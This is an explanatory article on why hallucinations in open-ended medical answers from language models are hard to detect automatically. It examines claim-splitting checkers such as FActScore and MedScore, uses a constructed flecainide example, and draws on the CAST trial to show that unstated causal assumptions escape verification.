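# Why hallucinations in open-ended medical answers are hard to detect

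## Open-ended medical answers and how they are checked

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical questions from patients and doctors. Most of these answers are open-ended, meaning that the model writes several sentences of explanation and advice instead of picking from fixed options, and no single reference answer settles whether it is right. Some answers contain hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported. In medicine, these can lead to the wrong drug or a missed diagnosis. Doctors can find hallucinations by reading the answers, but this is slow and costly, so researchers have built automatic checkers. Most of these split an answer into short claims, look up evidence for each one and count how many the evidence supports.

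### Why free text has no answer key

In a multiple-choice exam, the examiner stores the correct letter for each question. A program compares the model's letters with the stored ones, and the share that match is the model's accuracy. This scoring takes no medical knowledge. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that, of fourteen models run in September 2026, the best reach 94.7% on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. This is above the human-expert baseline.

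Withholding the multiple-choice options and asking for the answer in words lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. *ROUNDS* (2026), a study of diagnosis with seven models, reports a smaller fall, from 76.9% to 57.0%, though one small model (Qwen3-4B) dropped from 79% to 25% on a set of skin cases. Part of the loss may come from the questions, since a question written around four options can be vague without them. Still, a model that picks the right drug from a list may well fail to name it without the list.

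These exam questions still have one stored correct answer when the options are removed. A correct reply can be worded in many ways, so Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge whether each reply meant the same as the stored answer. Questions about what a particular patient should do have no such stored answer. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built on Chinese online consultations, does not match replies against a reference, because several different replies may be clinically appropriate at the same point in a consultation. The survey *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025) lists word overlap with a reference as one measure for open-ended answers. This measure can miss a reversed meaning, because nearly every word still matches when "not" is added to a recommendation.

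Rubrics are the main alternative. Doctors, or another model, write a list of criteria for each question, and a grader model marks which ones the answer meets. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well rubrics catch errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3, had a second model insert one clinical error into each, and graded both versions against the same rubric. The altered answers often kept their score. In one case, a hundredfold error in a dose made no distinguishable difference to the score. Clinical reviewers looked at a sample and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change diagnosis or management. Rubrics did best where a criterion named the specific fact that was wrong, but nobody can write a criterion in advance for every false thing a model might add. In principle, a checker that starts from the statements in the answer avoids this problem.

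A constructed example will serve to show how such a checker works. A doctor asks about a patient who had a heart attack and whose heart monitor now shows frequent extra beats. A model replies:

> Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are linked to sudden death. Flecainide suppresses these beats, so it is a sensible choice for this patient, who has no symptoms, as long as kidney function is normal.

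Flecainide is a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The advice is dangerous, but a reader couldn't tell that from the wording, and most of the individual facts in the answer are true.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers in language generation first used "hallucination" for text that strays from a source, typically a summary that departs from the article it summarises. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something, possibly true, that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

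Faithfulness means agreement with a supplied source, while factuality means agreement with what is known about the world, and an answer can have one without the other. If the model had been given a page from an outdated handbook that recommends flecainide after a heart attack, the advice in the example would be faithful but still dangerous. If the page instead described the drug without mentioning the kidneys, and the model added that the kidneys clear part of it, that addition would be true but unfaithful. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call such a true addition a factual hallucination. Their annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that isn't in the source, were wrong, so with the models of that time,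 absence from the source was a decent proxy for falsehood.

Checking a clinical note only against what was said in the consultation can count reasonable medical inferences as hallucinations. For example, a doctor who hears about burning stomach pain and antacids might write "likely peptic ulcer disease", even though the patient never used that phrase. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a model judge notes that another model had written from 100 consultation transcripts. When the judge counted everything not explicit in the transcript as hallucinated, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it was told to accept reasonable medical inference and given medical terminologies to consult, the rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. This is a company's study of its own method, and similar averages do not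 prove that the judge and the humans flagged the same claims.

A question typed into a chatbot usually comes with no source document, so the answer can only be checked against medical knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model writes its answer from passages retrieved for the question, so the answer can be checked against both those passages and medical knowledge.

Definitions of hallucination also differ on how confident the model must sound. Sun, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information*, use the word for incorrect AI output that looks plausible and fits its context. They distinguish it from mistakes in patient records and misinformation spread among the public, though the categories overlap. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the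 word for errors that the model states without any sign of doubt. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

### From answer to verdict in four steps

The usual way to check an open-ended answer is decompose-then-verify, which splits the answer into atomic claims (short statements that can be checked independently) and tests each against evidence. According to *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), most current pipelines descend from FActScore, a system introduced by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). The full process has four steps.

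**Splitting.** An answer goes in and a list of atomic claims comes out. A language model does the work, following a few worked examples in its instructions. The reason for going below the sentence is that sentences mix true and false. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in text by the ChatGPT of the time, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. The flecainide answer might yield this list:

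1. Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are linked to sudden death.
2. Flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats.
3. The patient has no symptoms.
4. Flecainide is a sensible choice for this patient.
5. Flecainide is a sensible choice if kidney function is normal.

The word "so", which carried the argument, has no place in it.

**Retrieval.** Each claim now becomes a search query. A component called the retriever ranks the passages in a collection by how well they match the query and returns a handful that may be relevant. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the method to medical answers, fetches the five best-matching passages for each claim from research abstracts, textbooks and a clinical reference work. Huang and colleagues had also included Wikipedia at first, but dropped it after the retriever returned plot points from medical films and television series.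 Iqbal and colleagues search the web and the PubMed database of biomedical abstracts in parallel, and let a model rewrite the query based on what it has already found.

A verifier model judges whether the passages found for a claim support it, refute it or do neither. Ideally, the model bases this decision on entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. For example, a passage reporting that flecainide reduced extra beats in patients after a heart attack entails claim 2 for such patients. Claim 3 cannot be checked this way because no medical library contains a record of this patient's symptoms.

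Checkers differ in how they treat undecided cases. The FActScore verifier has only two verdicts, so it labels a claim "not supported" whether the source contradicts it or never mentions it. Iqbal and colleagues' verifier can also abstain, and it gives each verdict a confidence between 0 and 1. If it abstains or its confidence is below a threshold, the system searches again, for up to five rounds.

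Claim 4 raises another difficulty, because a treatment can be right in general and wrong for the person asking. Iqbal and colleagues had annotators label 2,524 short excerpts from medical answers twice, once as general statements and once for the patient or question at hand. The two labels differed for 4.9% of the excerpts. Most of these seem to have been false in general but true in context, since 13.6% of all excerpts were false in general and only 10.5% were false in context. That leaves roughly 1% that were true in general but wrong for the patient or question. The annotators agreed only moderately on the second label, so this estimate is uncertain. It does suggest that errors like the one in claim 4 are uncommon, but they would still be a serious problem if they are the ones that kill patients.

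**Correction.** The last step takes the original answer, the claims that failed and the evidence against them, and returns a revised answer. Many systems skip this step and return only a score. Min and colleagues explored correction only briefly, and *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* mentions, as one of several remedies, modules that revise unsupported claims after the answer is generated. Correction only addresses claims that the verifier rejects, so if the verifier approves claim 4, the doctor receives the same advice as before.

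### What the score leaves out

To turn the verdicts into one number, the usual formula is

factuality score = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer.

A longer version of the flecainide answer could contain ten claims. Nine are true, including that extra beats after a heart attack are linked to sudden death, that flecainide suppresses them, that it comes as a tablet, that the kidneys clear part of it, and that dizziness is a common side effect. The tenth wrongly recommends the drug for this patient. A checker that judges all ten claims correctly gives the answer a score of 90%. The score would also be 90% if the recommendation were right and the side effect wrong, because it doesn't measure what happens to a patient who follows the answer. Adding ten more true claims about tablets would raise the dangerous answer's score to 95%.

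Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured the effect on general questions. They had GPT-4o write answers and then falsify the most important piece of information in each, leaving the rest nearly untouched. The average FActScore fell from 82.6% to 76.6% on questions with one correct answer, and from 83.6% to 78.8% on broader requests, such as a short biography. These answers contained between 22 and 29 claims on average, so the drop is about what the formula should produce for one or two false claims. Deleting the key information instead of falsifying it left the score unchanged, because FActScore checks only the claims an answer contains.

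One proposed check has a model mark which claims are vital to the question and flags the answer if any of those claims is unsupported. It caught 89.5% of the falsified answers to single-answer questions, but also flagged 45.0% of the unaltered ones. On broader requests, it flagged 73.8% of falsified answers and 52.7% of unaltered ones, a small difference. Part of the problem is that nobody can say for certain which facts in a biography are vital. In a medical answer, what the patient is told to do is an obvious candidate, but a warning tucked into the last sentence may matter just as much.

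### A method built on biographies

Equal weighting was a deliberate simplification that suited the task. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Human annotators did this first, at about $4 per biography, and found support for 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims and 42.5% of those from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. An automatic version then produced average scores within two percentage points of the human ones, but averages can agree even when individual judgements are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out.

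They also stated three assumptions behind the score: it is beyond dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because facts such as birthplaces and film credits meet these conditions fairly well, and they warned against using the score where facts are nuanced or debatable, or where texts in the source often conflict.

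SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended FActScore's approach to general factual questions. A model can earn a perfect FActScore by writing only two low-risk sentences. According to Wanner and colleagues, SAFE addresses this by setting the number of supported facts an answer needs to count as complete. It still weights all facts equally.

Medical answers differ from sentences like "Michael Collins was a pilot", on which earlier checkers had worked well. Huang and colleagues point to advice ("I recommend you take ibuprofen"), hypotheticals about what to do if the pain gets worse, and statements that hold only for the situation under discussion.

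### When the evidence disagrees

The assumption that sources do not conflict is the hardest to keep in medicine, where studies of the same treatment regularly reach opposite results. Doctors deal with this through evidence-based medicine, which bases clinical decisions on the best available research, clinical judgement and the patient's values. It weights the research by study quality, following a rough order.

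Randomised trials, and reviews that pool several of them, provide the strongest evidence on whether a treatment works. Researchers assign patients to the treatment or to a comparison by chance, so the two groups should differ only in what they receive, and a difference in deaths points to the treatment as its cause. Observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people whose treatment they did not assign, come next. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sicker patients, the drug will look harmful even when it helps, and statistical adjustment only partly removes such distortions. Mechanistic reasoning ranks lowest. It means predicting what a treatment will do for the patient from a mechanism, the causal steps by which a treatment or disease produces an effect in the body. Every step can be correct and the prediction can still be wrong, because the treatment may have a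 second effect that nobody considered.

Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, trials start with a high rating and observational studies with a low one. Reviewers then mark evidence down for faults such as bias or too few patients, and can mark an observational study up if the effect is very large.

The factuality score does not rank evidence by strength unless someone builds that in. Without a ranking, either a passage from a pharmacology textbook or the report of a randomised trial can decide the verdict. A checker can then accept the flecainide advice based on a passage about how the drug acts on the heart, even when a randomised trial in the same collection refutes the advice.

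## Splitting prose into claims that can be checked

A verifier checks only the claim it receives. If splitting has removed the words that made a statement wrong, the verifier can assess the claim correctly and still miss the error in the answer. Splitting can also turn a sound answer into false claims. Both problems seem more common with medical advice than with the biographies FActScore was built for.

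### Why medical prose resists splitting

Medical advice is often conditional, and splitting it into claims can remove the conditions. Huang and colleagues, who developed MedScore, give the example of a sentence saying that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, the doctor may suggest a specialist who knows them better. GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), following FActScore's instructions, extracted "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The answer never said that the tests were rare or uncommon, and the third claim omits the condition under which the doctor may recommend a specialist.

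Hedges cause a similar problem, because they determine how much evidence a statement needs. "Flecainide may suppress extra heartbeats" is true if the drug works in some patients, but the same sentence without "may" is a stronger claim. A splitter can make a claim too strong by dropping a hedge, or hard to refute by adding one.

Advice is often phrased as a command, such as "Keep the splint on," which is neither true nor false. The splitter has to restate it as a claim, perhaps that wearing a splint helps the bone heal. Pronouns and phrases like "these beats" or "the surgery" are also unclear without the sentence before them.

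Facts also appear in reports of what somebody said. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a doctor on an internet forum wrote that "most surgeons I know" recommend four to eight weeks off heavy work after the removal of a ganglion, a type of cyst. A language model reworded the reply for the patient to say that, based on the doctor's knowledge, most surgeons recommend this. The splitter then removed the reference to the doctor's knowledge and added the name of the operation. One doctor's impression of some colleagues had become a claim about surgeons in general, and the verifier rejected it because the passages it was given contained no such general recommendation.

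### The flecainide answer, split too finely and too coarsely

The five claims listed earlier for the flecainide answer were a fairly careful split. A splitter that cuts wherever it can might return these instead:

1. Extra heartbeats can follow a heart attack.
2. Extra heartbeats are linked to sudden death.
3. Flecainide suppresses these beats.
4. It is a sensible choice.
5. The patient has no symptoms.
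6. Kidney function is normal.

The answer gave normal kidney function as a condition for its advice, but claim 6 states it as a finding about the patient. Claim 4 needs the name of the drug, but even "Flecainide is a sensible choice" is true for some people with rhythm disorders and otherwise healthy hearts. The advice is dangerous because of the heart attack, which now appears only in claim 1. Since the verifier checks each claim separately, it could mark the first four as supported, leave the last two undecided and never flag the advice.

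Some tools for improving splits would make this cut. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a grammar parser to find claims that are not yet atomic. The parser flags adverbial clauses, which would include "as long as kidney function is normal", and a repair step then splits them from the rest of the claim. This may do little harm in the social media posts, encyclopedia entries and news stories used to test it, but in medicine the clause often says who should not take the drug.

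The opposite mistake is to check the whole second sentence of the answer as one claim. This keeps the condition and the word "so" with the advice, but it gives a single verdict to a true statement about what flecainide does to extra beats and a false one about what this patient should take. A passage about the drug's effect on heart rhythm matches much of the sentence and might be enough for the verifier to return "supported". A "refuted" verdict doesn't identify which part the correction step should change.

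*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) graded the same answers claim by claim and sentence by sentence. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences counted as correct. A single error makes a whole sentence incorrect, and the sentence figure also includes subjective remarks that the claim figure leaves out. Two grading models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims, depending on which model had written the text, and on 82% to 85% of sentences.

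A better claim for the flecainide answer lies somewhere between the two sizes:

> For a patient with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack and no symptoms, flecainide is a sensible treatment if kidney function is normal.

This claim names the drug, the patient group and the condition, so a trial in such patients could refute it. But no single claim in the list, including this one, states the causal reasoning behind "so".

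### Seven ways to get a claim wrong

Huang and colleagues sorted the faults they saw into a taxonomy. The examples in the table are theirs, shortened.

| Fault | In the answer | Extracted claim | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | I spoke to your doctor about tetanus. | I spoke to your doctor. | No medical source records the conversation. |
| Hallucinated | Even with a scaphoid fracture (a broken wrist bone), a cast is usually enough. | A scaphoid fracture can occur. | The answer didn't assert this. |
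| Incomplete | People told they have low fertility may still conceive. | People may still conceive. | The group is missing. |
| Incorrectly structured | Keep the splint on as directed. | Keep the splint on. | A command has no truth value. |
| Context-dependent | If you stop these exercises, they won't help your pain. | They won't be effective. | "They" could be anything. |
| Redundant | Don't worry about daily changes in your symptoms. | Don't worry. Don't worry about daily changes. | The same point counts twice. |
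| Omitted | Quick weight loss is never healthy. | None | A checkable statement never reaches the verifier. |

These faults can push the score either way. An unverifiable claim tends to fail, which lowers the score of an answer that may be sound. Incomplete and context-dependent claims can raise the score instead. Huang and colleagues found that very general claims match many passages, so the verifier accepts them even when they are false for the case at hand. This happens to "Flecainide is a sensible choice", and it is worse for a patient's safety than a sound answer scoring too low.

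### What 382 claims showed

To measure how common the faults are, Huang and colleagues collected 300 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs and replies by verified doctors. They told Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to reword each reply in friendlier language without adding diagnoses or treatments, then ran different splitters on the reworded replies. FActScore and MedScore both used GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer published in 2024, uses a model trained to extract only verifiable claims.

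Two of the researchers labelled all 382 claims from ten randomly chosen answers. Their agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lower half of the table shows the share of claims that each judge accepted, averaged over answers.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from the ten answers | 212 | 86 | 24 |
| Valid claims among them | 36 (17%) | 64 (74.4%) | 22 (91.7%) |
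| Claims per answer, all 300 answers | 28.6 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims at all | 0% | 0% | 14.67% |
| Score, GPT-4o judging from memory | 32.0% | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| Score, Mistral Small 3 judging from memory | 46.1% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| Score, Mistral Small 3 with retrieved passages | 50.0% | 70.1% | 68.2% |

The remaining 60 of the 382 claims came from Core, a filter by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that removes duplicate and unfaithful claims from another splitter's list. Core deleted 26 of MedScore's 86 claims, but 22 of those 26 were valid, so the share of valid claims fell slightly, to 70%.

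Over a third of FActScore's claims were unverifiable, and nearly a quarter depended on missing context. VeriScore produced by far the cleanest list of claims, but it did so by leaving out most of the answer. MedScore found 64 valid claims in the same ten answers from which VeriScore extracted 22. VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers, although all of them were based on a doctor's advice, so it could not have caught any errors in those 44.

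The GPT-4o row is the most worrying for anyone who reads published factuality scores. With the same answers, judge and instructions, the score was 32%, 77% or 82% depending on the splitter. (VeriScore's average leaves out the 44 answers without claims.) Much of the gap probably comes from one instruction, which tells GPT-4o to answer "False" if it lacks context or cannot verify a claim. "Your doctor wanted to clarify a few things" then counts as a medical falsehood. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, tended to accept such claims as true, and FActScore's split scored 84% with it as the judge.

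Even changes to one splitter's instructions can have a large effect. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini eight worked examples but no description of the faults, GPT-4o accepted 44% of the resulting claims. It accepted 82% with the description alone and 77% with the full MedScore instructions, which include both. They still preferred the full instructions to the higher-scoring version, because without examples the splitter often wrote plausible inferences that weren't in the sentence.

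Ten answers is a small sample, and the people who labelled the claims also wrote the taxonomy and developed MedScore on this set of answers. At least the problem of missing claims also appears in about 10,000 health answers by ordinary users of Yahoo! Answers, where VeriScore returned no claims for 53.69% of answers, compared with 9.3% for MedScore. Some of these answers contain nothing to check, such as one that consists of the word "powder".

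### Why encyclopedic text splits better

Bouchard and colleagues got a very different result when two of them checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. The answers were three each on biographies, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. All but one of the claims (99.8%) were faithful to the answer. Another 13 needed surrounding context to make sense, and Gemini had missed only three claims.

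Part of the gap between 99.8% and FActScore's 17% comes from what the researchers counted. Bouchard and colleagues checked whether each claim agreed with the answer, so "I spoke to your doctor" would pass because it repeats what the answer says. FActScore's splits of medical answers also do much better on this narrower test, with only 7% of claims hallucinated and 14% incomplete.

The text probably explains some of the rest. Both studies counted claims that need missing context, and found rates of 3.2% for the encyclopedic answers and 23.6% for FActScore on medical ones. A reply to a patient uses phrases like "your pain" and "these exercises", which depend on context, whereas a request for facts about a mountain produces sentences that name the mountain. Medical vocabulary doesn't seem to be the difficulty, because the sample with the good result included answers about nerves, though only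 three.

The splitters also differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than GPT-4o-mini and was given different instructions, and changing the instructions alone raised GPT-4o-mini's share of valid claims from 17% to 74%. Neither group tried its splitter on the other's texts, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed. Still, a good result on biographies is weak evidence that a splitter can handle medical advice.

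Even a faithful claim can be too small to be useful. Some checkers turn each claim back into a question and see whether a model answers it consistently. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Asking for her profession doesn't test that claim, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The original sentence, which listed all five, would have made a better question.

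### Keeping conditions in the claim

MedScore addresses this problem by putting more information in each claim. It instructs the model to keep any conditions stated in the sentence, replace vague references using the surrounding text, and turn advice into statements, so "Take ibuprofen for pain" becomes "ibuprofen is helpful for pain". Its claims are about a quarter longer than FActScore's.

Turning advice into a statement can also remove what makes it dangerous. One Yahoo! user recommended treating a fever by bathing in lukewarm water with rubbing alcohol in it. Doctors warn against this because the body can absorb enough alcohol to cause poisoning. MedScore extracted two claims, that bathing in lukewarm water is a suggested method for managing a fever and that "Rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water". Huang and colleagues list both as valid. The second is true, but it leaves out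 the dangerous advice to bathe in the mixture.

Another answer mentioned laxatives as a way to lose weight quickly and then advised against them. MedScore's claim was "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss", which omits the warning. FActScore's version had nearly the same wording, and the researchers marked it as incomplete. This suggests that some of the 74.4% of claims rated valid might not satisfy a stricter reader.

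How much context the splitter puts back also matters. One worked example in MedScore's instructions is about a patient who is sore after surgery and should slowly become more active. The sample claims refer to "people with soreness" and leave out the surgery. In the flecainide answer, "this patient" could become "people with extra heartbeats" or "people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack". Flecainide suits some people in the first group, so only the second version exposes the error.

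Larger claims are also harder to match with evidence. A textbook may well discuss flecainide after a heart attack without mentioning symptoms or kidney function, and a strict verifier would then have to leave the claim undecided.

### Rewriting claims or copying them

Another approach splits the answer first and then rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. DnDScore, by Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025), does this using the full answer as context. When Huang and colleagues tried it on the forum answers, most of the claims were still invalid. "I spoke to your doctor" became "I spoke to the doctor responsible for your care", which is clearer but still can't be looked up. In a claim about a swollen wrist, the rewriting added that the healing followed an injury, which wasn't in the sentence.

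Tran and colleagues' repair step handles pronouns more cautiously. If a sentence about Einstein yields the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", the program inserts his name. It also checks that names and numbers from the sentence still appear after the split. This check covers people, organisations, places, dates and amounts but has no category for drugs, so in a medical answer it might catch a missing dose but not a missing drug name.

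A less obvious danger of rewriting is that the splitter may correct the answer. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025), a study unrelated to MedScore, describes a text with a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter writes his correct date of birth instead, the claim passes and the text gets credit for a fact it got wrong. Similarly, a splitter could replace a tenfold error in a drug dose with the usual dose, and the error would never reach the verifier.

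Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, avoid this by telling the splitter to copy claims word for word. Their system compares an answer with a supplied document, and copying ensures that the verifier checks the answer's own wording. However, copying also separates pronouns from the nouns they refer to. The verifier would receive "It is a sensible choice for this patient" with nothing to show what "it" is. The researchers call this the main bottleneck of their system, because the verifier tends to label such fragments as contradictions.

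Their scoring rule flags the whole answer if even one claim has more evidence against it than for it, so a single one of these mistakes can cause a false alarm. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, the system caught 89% to 98% of the hallucinated answers, depending on which of three small models did the splitting. However, only 31% to 51% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. The researchers don't report how many of the false alarms came from stray pronouns.

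### Splitting only where needed

One way to limit the damage from splitting is to split less. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from whole sentences. A model lists the pairs of things that a sentence connects, such as a drug and the symptom it treats, and a program joins these pairs into a network. If the network is in one piece and no two things are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each pair using the full sentence as context, then runs a new search for the parts it couldn't decide.

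The second sentence of the flecainide answer would probably count as simple. Flecainide connects to the extra beats, the patient and kidney function, and the patient connects to the absence of symptoms. The longest path, from the beats to the symptoms, has three links. The sentence would stay whole and keep its condition and its "so", but one verdict would again have to cover both the drug's effect and the advice.

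ElementCheck needs fewer model calls than most of its rivals. With GPT-4o-mini, it checked 17.5 units per answer and made 26 calls, against 33.6 units and 45 calls for VeriScore and 94 units and 125 calls for SAFE. Only FastFact, which relies more on the model's internal knowledge, needed fewer calls (23), and its verdicts were less accurate. Wang and colleagues also compared accuracy on 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck and VeriScore both covered, giving each type of verdict equal weight. ElementCheck was about as accurate at separating supported sentences from the rest (73.8% against 74.4%), and more accurate when it also had to tell refuted sentences from undecided ones (57.1% against 51.8%). At least on these texts, checking larger units did not reduce accuracy.

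They tested the system on general and scientific writing, though, not on medical advice. Its first step discards commands and subjective comments as uncheckable. This is reasonable for an essay, but in a medical answer, a command like "Take flecainide twice a day" is the sentence that most needs checking. Anyone adapting the method for medicine would have to change that filter first.

### What the answer left out

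All these methods work on the text of the answer, so none can detect what the answer should have said but didn't. Suppose the model had left out its advice and written only that frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are linked to sudden death and that flecainide suppresses them. Any competent splitter would extract two claims, both true, so the answer would score 100%. But a doctor could easily conclude from it that the patient should have flecainide, because it doesn't warn that the drug is dangerous after a heart attack.

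Measures of a splitter's completeness do not detect a warning missing from the answer itself. The measure in *DecMetrics* checks whether the claims, taken together, cover the original text. It would detect that VeriScore had skipped half an answer, but it would give a perfect score to a split that covers everything in an answer without the warning.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that MedScore, like decompose-then-verify methods in general, does not measure what an answer leaves out. Measuring omissions would require a complete answer for comparison, and real patients' questions don't come with one. Even the doctors' replies in their collection leave things out, since each doctor decides what is worth writing in a forum post.

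Rubrics have an advantage here because doctors can often foresee what an answer must include, even if they can't foresee every false claim it might add. A cardiologist could require any answer that discusses flecainide to warn against using it after a heart attack, and the two-sentence answer would fail that criterion.

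## Causal assumptions that the answer does not state

Besides lacking a warning, the flecainide answer skips a step in its own argument. Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are linked to sudden death.
2. Flecainide suppresses these beats.
3. Suppressing these beats prevents deaths.
4. Flecainide is therefore a sensible choice for this patient.

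The answer never states that suppression prevents deaths. Only the word "so" hints at this claim, and splitting the answer removes that word, so the verifier never searches for evidence on it. The advice depends entirely on the claim because this patient has no symptoms to relieve, and the main benefit of a rhythm drug would be a lower risk of dying.

Readers can easily make the same assumption. In the 1980s, doctors knew that the beats were a warning sign and that several drugs suppressed them, but nobody had shown that suppressing them saved lives.

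### The trial that tested the assumption

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registration record. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor, and had mild symptoms or none. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that their average age was 61 and 18% were women. The patient in the example might well have qualified.

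Before the comparison began, doctors gave the patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked on the monitor whether the drug suppressed the beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who entered this phase. A drug suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients went on to the main part of the trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which.

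In April 1989, the investigators stopped both encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The final totals, which NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives, were 63 and 26 deaths. The investigators sorted them by cause:

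| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

For flecainide alone, 16 of 315 patients died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 7 of 309 on the matching placebo, according to the boxed warning on the US label, which DrugCentral reproduces. These numbers are small enough to leave some room for chance, so the case against flecainide rests partly on the results for encainide, a closely related drug. Moricizine stayed in the trial for a second phase, CAST-II, in which 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. The investigators stopped that phase early too.

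CAST didn't contradict either fact stated in the answer. Extra beats after a heart attack still signal a higher risk of sudden death, and flecainide still suppresses them. The trial refuted the assumption that suppressing the beats removes the risk. Perhaps the beats are mainly a sign of damaged heart muscle, so suppressing them doesn't repair the damage, and the drugs cause more dangerous rhythms. This can't be the whole explanation, because deaths from other heart problems also rose, most of them from shock after a new heart attack. When the investigators published their final analysis, they still didn't know how the drugs had killed people.

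The US label for flecainide, reproduced in RegDataLab's *Flecainide Acetate*, advises against using the drug after a recent heart attack. It also says that no controlled trial has shown flecainide to improve survival or prevent sudden death, although the answer assumes that it does.

### Why two supported claims don't support a "because"

Suppose a patient's record shows that he started an antibiotic on Monday and that his cold was gone by Friday. A checker can confirm both facts, but they don't show that the antibiotic cured the cold, since colds clear up without treatment and antibiotics don't act on the viruses that cause them. In general, evidence that A and B both happened does not show that B happened because of A, since that depends on what would have happened without A.

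Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, express this extra claim in the standard notation of causal inference:

causal effect = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Here Y is the outcome, such as death within ten months, and E is its average over a group of people. T is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for those who don't. "Do" means somebody assigns the treatment regardless of who would normally receive it. Without "do", E[Y | T = 1] is the death rate among people who happen to get the treatment, which is all an observational study can measure directly.

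A trial that assigns treatment by chance can estimate both terms. For encainide and flecainide in CAST, the effect was 8.3% − 3.5% = 4.8 percentage points, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Neither of the true claims in the flecainide answer is about this effect. The claim about sudden death compares people who have extra beats with people who don't, none of whom need be taking a drug. The claim about suppression is about the drug's effect on heartbeats recorded by a monitor, not on deaths.

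### Steps that medical answers skip

The flecainide answer contains two common mistakes, which can also occur separately. The first is treating an association as a cause. The second is treating a measurement as the outcome that matters to the patient.

Two things are often associated because a third factor affects both. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Pro did not treat a link between high blood fats and vaccination rates as evidence of a causal effect, because age, other illnesses and how often people see a doctor could explain it. An answer that reports this link and then tells patients how their cholesterol affects their vaccinations would be assuming a causal effect, even though the link is real.

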